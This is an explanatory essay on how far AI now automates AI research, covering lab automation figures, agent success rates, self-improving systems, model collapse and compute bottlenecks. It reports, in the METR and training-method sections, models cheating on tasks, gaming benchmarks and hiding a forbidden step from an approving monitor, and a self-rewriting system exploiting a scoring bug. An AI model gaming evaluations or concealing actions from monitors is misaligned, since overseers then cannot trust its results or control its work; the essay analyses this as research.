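AI labs have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The figures below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, except the share for AL3, which is calculated from the others.

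| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | about 65% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution | none |

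The share at AL4 rose very quickly from below 1 per cent in February. But a task at AL4 starts with a person's prompt, so even if all of Anthropic's research reached this level, people would still be choosing what to work on. Only AL5 requires Claude to choose a good question, so a share near 100 per cent at AL4 would not be evidence that it can.

Claude also does the rating, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Most of the work is only one level below AL4, so if Claude wrongly rated even a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 per cent instead of 26. That error would not explain the rise since February unless Claude had also started rating more generously.

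Anthropic has a second internal measure with the same weakness. On the most open-ended tasks staff give its coding agent, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded without corrections. Engineers also choose the tasks, and will tend to choose ones the agent has a fair chance of completing.

### OpenAI's research intern

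OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

An agent that "can carry out" a task may still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. An intern who needs this much help on tasks of a day or less can still be valuable, but is much less capable than one who can finish several days of work alone.

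*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures, which OpenAI published in November. Agents' success rate had risen from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results differed greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

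The last figure qualifies the finding that agents did all the engineering in the shadow evaluations. An academic project mostly needs new code that works once. A laboratory's inference software is large, already heavily optimised and shared by many teams, so a change can go wrong in more ways. Agents may be able to do most of the engineering for one experiment without being able to do the same on a company's core systems.

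OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research. Use of the agents grew across the research cycle between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because researchers may want to do the planning themselves, or may spend so little time on it that handing it over would save them no time.

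Naam reads OpenAI's data much less favourably. He concludes that agents can do real research tasks of only about 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and that this limit has stayed roughly the same. That could be true even though success on tasks of two to four hours has doubled. If agents still fail a fifth of 15-minute tasks because the instructions were vague or a tool was missing, the limit stays at 15 minutes however much they improve on longer tasks.

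OpenAI's success rates are more relevant to work with good tests, and Naam's threshold is the better guide to work that nobody will check carefully. At a 46 per cent success rate, three independent attempts at the same task have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The real chance is lower because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, but if a quick test can identify a successful attempt, low reliability mostly means using more computing power. If checking each attempt takes an expert half a day, checking three could take more of the expert's time than doing the task by hand.

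### How cheating changes the score

In June 2026 METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of some length. It solves 40 honestly, gets a passing score on 30 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore within the model's 50 per cent horizon unless cheating counts as failure. Because METR's suite has so few very long tasks, a moderate difference in success rates can change the horizon more than twentyfold.

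The strict count is closer to what a laboratory cares about, because a cheated result is worthless and possibly worse than an obvious failure. But it may understate what the model could do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without it.

Cheating was rarer in the study of training methods, where monitors found it in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that had to approve their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but they can't know how many cases the monitors missed.

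Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluations. The agents repeatedly dropped more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. One possible reason is that an agent has less to gain from cheating when its success isn't judged by a single number.

### Whether research judgement is a separate ability

Anthropic and its critics agree that people still choose research directions better than agents do, but they disagree about why. The gap should close with the next few generations of models if agents' judgement improves along with their other abilities. But if judgement needs a different kind of training, agents could become very good engineers and still be poor researchers for years.

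The most direct evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research comes from Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with researchers' own next moves. Claude's share of wins had risen to 64 per cent with Mythos Preview. But all 129 cases came from sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, a second Claude, acting as judge, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

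Combining these figures gives a rough comparison across a whole project. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns, Claude's suggestion is better than the researcher's choice about 31 per cent of the time. It would be better half the time only if about two-thirds of the decisions were wrong turns. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion because it catches many mistakes, but a researcher who always followed its advice would replace good decisions as well as bad ones. The comparison covers only single steps within an investigation that a person had already chosen.

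Other results suggest that the agents' judgement is already good in some respects. Their starting hypotheses resembled those of the experts, and human ideas gave no advantage in the search for training methods. In trial runs without extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, which suggests that judgement is not wholly separate from general ability.

The evidence for a separate ability is that the agents performed unevenly. One system could repair a crashing machine without help but could not recognise that its project was failing, even after its own reviewer had repeatedly told it so. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions and it made sweeping changes based on a single example. They also cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex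 board game but had not improved after 30 tries.

A plausible reason for the unevenness is that reinforcement learning suits code, which a computer can check at once. Finding out whether a research direction was good may take months, and the result is often ambiguous because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution. A laboratory that wanted to train judgement directly would therefore have far fewer training examples, and each would be expensive.

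"Judgement" may also be too broad a word. The people who ran the shadow evaluations disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had locked themselves into an early belief, and each would need a different remedy. Giving the problem to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the failed attempts might fix lock-in. The agents already had that option but rarely used it to start again, so a laboratory could have the software do it automatically. A lack of creativity would be harder to fix that way.

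In its November assessment, METR found that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as Mowshowitz quotes it. METR doesn't describe those signs in the public version. Repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would be a more open test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them with stronger models. The main sign of progress to watch for is an agent abandoning a failing approach unprompted, while it still has time to try another.

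## Systems that rewrite or train themselves

In a small group of experiments, a language model modifies the system it belongs to by rewriting the program around it, writing its own training data or changing its own weights. These systems come closest to Yudkowsky's seed AI. Agents that run experiments for a laboratory are more common, but they usually work on a model other than their own. How much a system can improve itself depends on what it can change, how those changes are evaluated and whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

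### Programs that rewrite themselves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind around GPT-4. They wrote a short program, called an improver, that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a piece of code, so they could run it on itself. To do that, they needed a score for improvers:

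score of improver I = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

Here s is a first attempt at a task, u is the function that scores attempts, and I(u, s) is the attempt the improver returns. An improver therefore scores well if it finds good solutions to ordinary tasks. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that such an improver would also tend to be good at improving improvers.

"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)" had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite an improver, a program that uses the model to improve other code. The main task was to recover a hidden rule from strings of ones and zeros when some of the example answers were wrong. Average scores on new examples rose over the first three rounds. An improver taken after four rounds, and used unchanged, then beat the original on five other tasks, but by very different amounts. It scored 75 per cent against 21 on a standard logic problem, but only 22.1 against 20.6 on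 an assignment problem. None of the five tasks had been used in the improvement, so GPT-4 had found a better general way to search for solutions.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop made the improver worse on average. Only three of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, did little harm to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. Even GPT-4's gains were limited, because its weights never changed. Zelikman and colleagues did not call the system full recursive self-improvement, and doubted that its programs were better than those experts write by hand.

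The system also exploited a mistake in the scoring. One version reported an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent because it returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. If code compares a column of 100 predictions with a row of 100 labels, for instance, it makes 10,000 comparisons, and dividing the number of matches by 100 can give a score above 100 per cent. The loop kept whatever scored highest, so it would not have rejected this result.

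The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more ambitious system. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most useful changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent and repeated four steps 80 times:

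1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent, about level with the best open-source agent designed by people. The useful changes were sensible engineering. For example, later agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched the agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original version scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5.

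Two controls help to explain the gain. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, and scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so a bad change held back everything that followed. The first control is good evidence that gains can compound in the weak sense that improved agents were also better at making further improvements, but it is not evidence that each gain came faster than the last.

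The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent was deliberately basic and left plenty of easy improvements. Choosing the best of many agents on a small test also favours those that scored well by luck. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set, a gain about a third smaller. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

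Later systems remove some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights or the procedure that picks which agent to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by all its descendants. This is a sensible correction because the agent with the best score doesn't always produce the best successors.

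*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses an older distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The first control above is a small step toward it, but only within one benchmark.

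### Gains in real training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has had a measurable effect on the company's own models. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Good new programs join the population, and the cycle repeats.

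Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve low-level code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The new code ran 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of the model family it depends on. But the gain was very small compared with ordinary progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it would take about 110 such gains, compounded, to match one year of progress.

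Speeding up the same code further couldn't produce many more such gains. Code that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saved 1 per cent of total training time, the code accounted for only about 5 per cent of that total, which is the most that speeding it up could ever have saved. To get 110 such gains, a company would need many different targets, each with its own evaluator.

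People still have to set up each search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, a programmer first supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. This setup can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The search software is easier to reproduce. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

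In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler program called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, starts a short training run and keeps the edit if the model's error on unseen text falls. After about 700 experiments it had kept about 20 changes, which together made training 11 per cent faster. Nine or ten gains of this size, compounded, would equal one year of progress at a threefold annual rate.

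That comparison is too favorable to autoresearch. About one experiment in 35 succeeded, which is practical when a run takes minutes but not when it takes weeks on a huge cluster. A laboratory would have to search on small models and hope that the changes also helped large ones. Early gains are also usually the easiest, as METR's agents found when they tried to speed up NanoGPT. And the agent didn't benefit from the improvement, because the small model it had worked on was far too weak to replace the large one doing the research.

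In July 2026, the start-up Weco reported results for AIDE², its self-improving research agent. These results are weaker evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's because Weco was reporting on its own product, while Zhang and colleagues published their code and compared the system with controls.

### Models that write their own training data

All these programs leave the underlying model unchanged, so its abilities limit what they can achieve. Some researchers have tried to remove this limit by having a model generate its own training data.

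In Absolute Zero (2025), a model sets itself small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that leads to a given output. A computer runs the program to check the answer. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for setting puzzles that it solves only some of the time, since it learns nothing from puzzles it always or never solves. The trained model did better in coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems prepared by people. But the starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so only the puzzles were free of human data.

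*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this kind of training as the closest thing yet to a curriculum that runs itself. A better model can set and solve harder puzzles, so one gain helps produce the next. But the process is unstable. One study in the survey found that training normally collapses unless the designers control which puzzles enter the training data and tie the reward to something real. Another found that the model setting the puzzles drifts towards a narrow range that earns the reward, leaving the model that solves them little new to learn.

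In SEAL (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, trains on those notes, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to correct answers. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent when the model trained on the passage alone and 47 per cent with its own notes, slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model trained on one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

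### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If RL only brings out what a model can already do, pre-training limits how far self-training can go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether it does by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. RL-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but solved fewer problems than them with many attempts.

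Suppose a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. If RL raises the rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful but can't solve anything that was previously out of reach. It may also stop using rare approaches that worked on other problems, which would explain why the original model overtakes it given enough attempts.

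Two papers offer good replies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of the base models. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

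So short RL runs probably mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while longer and broader runs can add new ones. The distinction also becomes less clear when training continues for several rounds. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so RL will almost never find a success to reward. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to a half, the model will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for RL to work. Bringing out simple abilities can therefore let the model learn harder ones, provided that something can check the answers.

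### Model collapse

Self-training can make a model worse when nothing checks the data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a language model, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Each model lost some of the variety in the original data, starting with the rarest material, and later models produced increasingly poor text.

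Rare material disappears first because every sample is finite. If a phrase appears in an average of one in 1,000 items and a model generates 1,000 items, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those items then cannot recover it.

Laboratories can keep their real data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse did not occur when each generation trained on the original data plus all the data generated so far. To see why, suppose that each model only has to estimate an average, and that the random error from one batch of data has a variance of 1.

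If each generation trains only on a fresh batch from the previous model, its error adds to the errors it inherited, and after ten generations the variance is 10 times that of one generation. If each generation also keeps all the earlier batches, the tenth trains on ten batches, so the newest one shifts its estimate only a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much variance. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the variance of one generation. It never exceeds 1.65 times, even though the share of real data keeps shrinking.

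This shows that generated data doesn't have to ruin later models, but not that it improves them. In the example, no generation is more accurate than the first. To improve, the models need new outside data or a way to filter out bad examples.

### Zenil's argument and its assumptions

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned model collapse into a general argument against runaway self-improvement. Its steps are:

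1. Runaway self-improvement requires independence, so the share of training data that comes from the outside world must shrink towards zero.
2. A language model learns by matching the patterns in its training data.
3. Each generation learns from a finite sample, so it misses rare cases and its output becomes less varied.
4. Without outside data, nothing pulls the model back towards the truth, so its random errors accumulate.
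5. A model's output can't contain more information about the world than the model already has.
6. A learned judge has the same weaknesses, and a model will learn to exploit a simple fixed score.
7. So self-training leads to collapse instead of an explosion, unless the system also builds and tests explicit models such as programs or causal theories.

The fourth step rests on a short formula. If α is the share of outside data, then

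next error = (1 − α) × current error + new random error

The variance of the error grows every generation without limit if α is zero, but if α stays at 0.1, it levels off at about 5.3 times the variance that one generation adds. Zenil also proves that an ideal model, with no random error, converges on the truth for any constant α above zero. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first step.

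That step doesn't fit the systems in use. In a later version of their paper, Zenil and his co-authors accept that a loop without people can still draw on outside evidence. For example, AlphaEvolve can time new code on real chips, and Absolute Zero runs the programs it writes.

A shrinking share of outside data doesn't always lead to collapse. In the averaging example, that share tends to zero but the error stays bounded, because the older data remain and each new batch matters less. Zenil's formula assumes that every generation adds the same amount of random error, which isn't true if the data set keeps growing.

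The fifth step is correct but less restrictive than it sounds. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet knowing the rules doesn't make anyone a good player. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman at chess by working out the consequences of those rules through self-play. In much research, too, the information may be available long before anyone has done the computation that makes it useful. The later version similarly notes that two methods with the same information can differ greatly in what they find with limited computing power.

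Zenil makes an important exception in his sixth step, where he accepts that a model can improve without outside data when a formal, executable environment, such as a game or a compiler, determines what is correct. He adds that the judge must be perfect, but this is stricter than necessary. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct, and a judge passes 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. About 82 per cent of the solutions that pass are correct, so the next model can learn from better data than the last model produced. If the model judges its own work and passes 90 per cent of both kinds, the share of correct solutions stays at half.

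An imperfect judge can therefore help if it catches mistakes that the model would miss. But training also makes the model more likely to produce the wrong solutions that pass, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. Over several rounds, the 20 per cent can rise until the judge is no longer useful. This part of Zenil's argument holds up well. It gives a reason to expect limited gains from weak judges, but it doesn't prove that language models can't improve themselves.

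### Why the judge matters

Gains from self-improvement tend to last while there is an independent way to tell better results from worse. Without one, they usually stall, or the system starts exploiting the score. The survey by Chen and colleagues finds this pattern across its 1,250 papers and ranks the methods of evaluation from most to least reliable.

| Judge | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
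| Formal checker | Proof checker | Someone may have specified the wrong goal |
| Running the result | Software tests, benchmarks | Tests are incomplete, and systems learn to exploit them |
| Learned judge | A language model that grades answers | Its own ability limits it, and its errors become targets |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between attempts | They can reward confident mistakes |

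Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One person classified the papers, most of which were months old, and the survey can't cover what laboratories keep private. But experiments that directly compare loops with and without outside checks also support the pattern. In one, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions again added more new information. In the later version of Zenil's paper, a system that learned from its own evidence became perfectly consistent with itself but no better on outside tests, while one that received independently verified observations kept improving.

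Two methods described in the survey seem to contradict the pattern. One improves a model's programming by training it on its own unchecked code, and the other relies only on the model's judgement of its own solutions. These gains may come from making the model more consistent at things it already sometimes gets right. If so, they should run out once it is consistent, but nobody has established where they stop.

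A system that trains itself needs a stable training procedure as well as a reliable way to judge its outputs. In one study of RL for programming, the share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests were reliable.

A-Evolve-Training shows why a second judge helps. People chose the goal and the range of changes allowed, and an AI system then ran all the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human help. It proposed changes to the data and training method, launched the runs and chose what to keep. Its internal score reached record highs while results on the external target stopped improving, a problem it could not have detected from the internal score alone. The system noticed the mismatch and began to treat changes that raised only the internal score as suspect. It finished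 eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

Several groups now try to improve the evaluator along with the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, develops its agents and their evaluators together, because a fixed test becomes less useful as agents get better at it. This could keep the test demanding, but the agents and evaluators could also drift towards the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this approach avoids the problem or only moves it.

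The lack of a good judge is most serious when choosing what to research. SoundnessBench, another project in the survey, had 12 leading models rate 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and compared their ratings with those of human reviewers. The models were consistently too optimistic, so a laboratory couldn't yet rely on them alone to filter out unsound ideas. Better models may fix this, since their ratings can be checked against human ones. It is harder to test whether a system has noticed that its current question is no longer worth asking.

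## Whether compute, data or human judgement will hold the loop back

Even if AI could do everything human researchers do, a laboratory would still need chips for experiments, training data and time to train its models. People would probably want to check each new model before it helped to build the next. A shortage of any of these could stop progress from accelerating, unless the laboratory could make up for it with more of something else.

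### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 sizeable experiments a year. AI then gives it the equivalent of a million researchers, but no more chips. Labour and compute are substitutes if the researchers can use theory or very small tests to work out in advance which experiments would fail, because they will then learn far more from the 1,000 experiments they do run. Labour and compute are complements if nobody can tell whether an idea works without a full experiment, because the laboratory will still test only 1,000 ideas a year and most of its researchers will have nothing useful to do.

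The elasticity of substitution measures where a laboratory falls between these extremes. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
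| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |

Research effort has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, the ceiling has little effect until labour has grown enormously. With a million times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives 24 times the research effort, while an elasticity of 1 gives 1,000 times.

### Two answers from the same data

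Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

Their first version counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because bigger models may need bigger experiments. Computing power got cheaper, but the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies did not replace them with researchers, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers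 are useless without extra experiments.

If the first version is right, AI researchers can keep adding to research effort on a fixed stock of chips, and whether progress explodes depends on the return to research. If the second is right, research effort soon reaches a ceiling. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

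The data are too poor to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and the second version depends on how that number changed. The first version's estimate of 2.58 is also shaky, because it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they priced chips differently.

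### How much compute research uses

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the rest used about nine times as much. That is very different from the figure of a third for the same company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions to Epoch AI's for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. "Experiments" here covers all training that did not directly shape the weights of a released model, and outsiders don't know what that training consists of.

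Whitfill and Wu's elasticities would not change if their ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but both estimates could be wrong if companies used a growing share of their compute for experiments as models became more expensive.

The 10 per cent figure is evidence that companies value experiments highly, since OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times larger by giving up everything else and chose not to. But it also leaves a lot of room for choosing experiments better. If half of a laboratory's experiments produce no useful information, researchers who could identify those in advance could run twice as many useful ones on the same chips. This gain is available only once, because better selection can't save any more compute when every experiment is already worth running.

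### Can better experiments get round the limit?

Epoch AI had argued that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which is low enough to stop a software-only acceleration early. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that the same elasticity would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. He thinks such a low limit is implausible because those researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, and find better ideas to test, and manufacturing has no close equivalent to these options.

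Davidson also gives reasons to distrust any estimate based on manufacturing data. The data usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research would change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess of eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

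Davidson's best argument is that experiments come to need less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute a model of a given ability needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments then both grow, so it matters much less whether labour can replace experiments. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments must use models close to the best available, so their number stays the same. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

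Davidson himself guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, so the limit would matter only late in the process. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That range is wide, and he labelled the piece a rough research note, but even a 10 per cent chance is high enough to take seriously.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill show how much a moderate limit could matter. They set the elasticity at 1, so there is no ceiling, and estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Adding labour alone then works a third as well as adding both, which divides the return to research by three. All their estimates of that return then fall below 1, so the acceleration would fade. However, this calculation holds the supply of experiments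 fixed. If experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, much of the lost return comes back.

Ho and Whitfill think that further argument from existing data will achieve little, and they propose experiments on three questions:

- **Compute.** Researchers would receive randomly chosen compute budgets, and the test would compare how many useful improvements they found.
- **Scale.** Methods discovered in small training runs would go into larger ones, to find out whether the gains survive.
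- **Data.** Experimenters would vary the algorithms and the training data separately, to find out how much progress comes from each.

Only a few companies could run the second experiment at full scale, because it requires a frontier training run. The first is more affordable, but it would last only weeks or months. Davidson infers from long-run economic data that people find ways to use an abundant input once they have had time to reorganise, and the experiment might be too short to show this. Theory hasn't filled the gap either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published in October, leaves out limits from training compute and experiment compute.

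### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years and attributing to algorithms any improvement that training compute doesn't explain. Using this method, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two-thirds each year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates that also cover the other stages of development. One is 3.5-fold a year, and the other, published by Ho in February 2026, is tenfold.

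Over three years, threefold annual progress compounds to a factor of 27 and tenfold annual progress to a factor of 1,000. The tenfold figure doesn't show that progress has sped up, because it counts more stages than the 2024 study. It also relies on uncertain estimates of how much compute companies have used since 2024.

All these methods normally assume that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without some of the main innovations of that period, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same error. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed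 by less than a factor of 10. Even after adding estimates for untested innovations, the reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

The missing gains seem to appear only in larger training runs. The biggest came from the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger runs of 2017 and estimated an advantage of about 77-fold. These comparisons used the same two designs and differed only in the amount of compute. If companies simply train the same transformer on ever larger clusters, someone measuring progress against the LSTM will therefore record steady algorithmic gains.

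At 2023 compute levels, their reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, account for about 1,300-fold. Everything else in the reconstruction multiplies that by only 2.6.

This history is discouraging for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing. It would no longer get the extra gains from using existing methods at a larger scale, and would depend on finding new methods that help at its present scale. Most of the past discoveries in the reconstruction helped little, and the two that mattered most came five years apart. The results also weaken Davidson's argument based on the past decade, because growing training runs could have kept measured progress steady even if a shortage of experiments was slowing the discovery of new methods.

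But the evidence is indirect. The models had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated a very long way. The study covers pre-training up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced many of the later gains. Companies also had less reason to look for methods that suit a fixed cluster while their clusters were growing.

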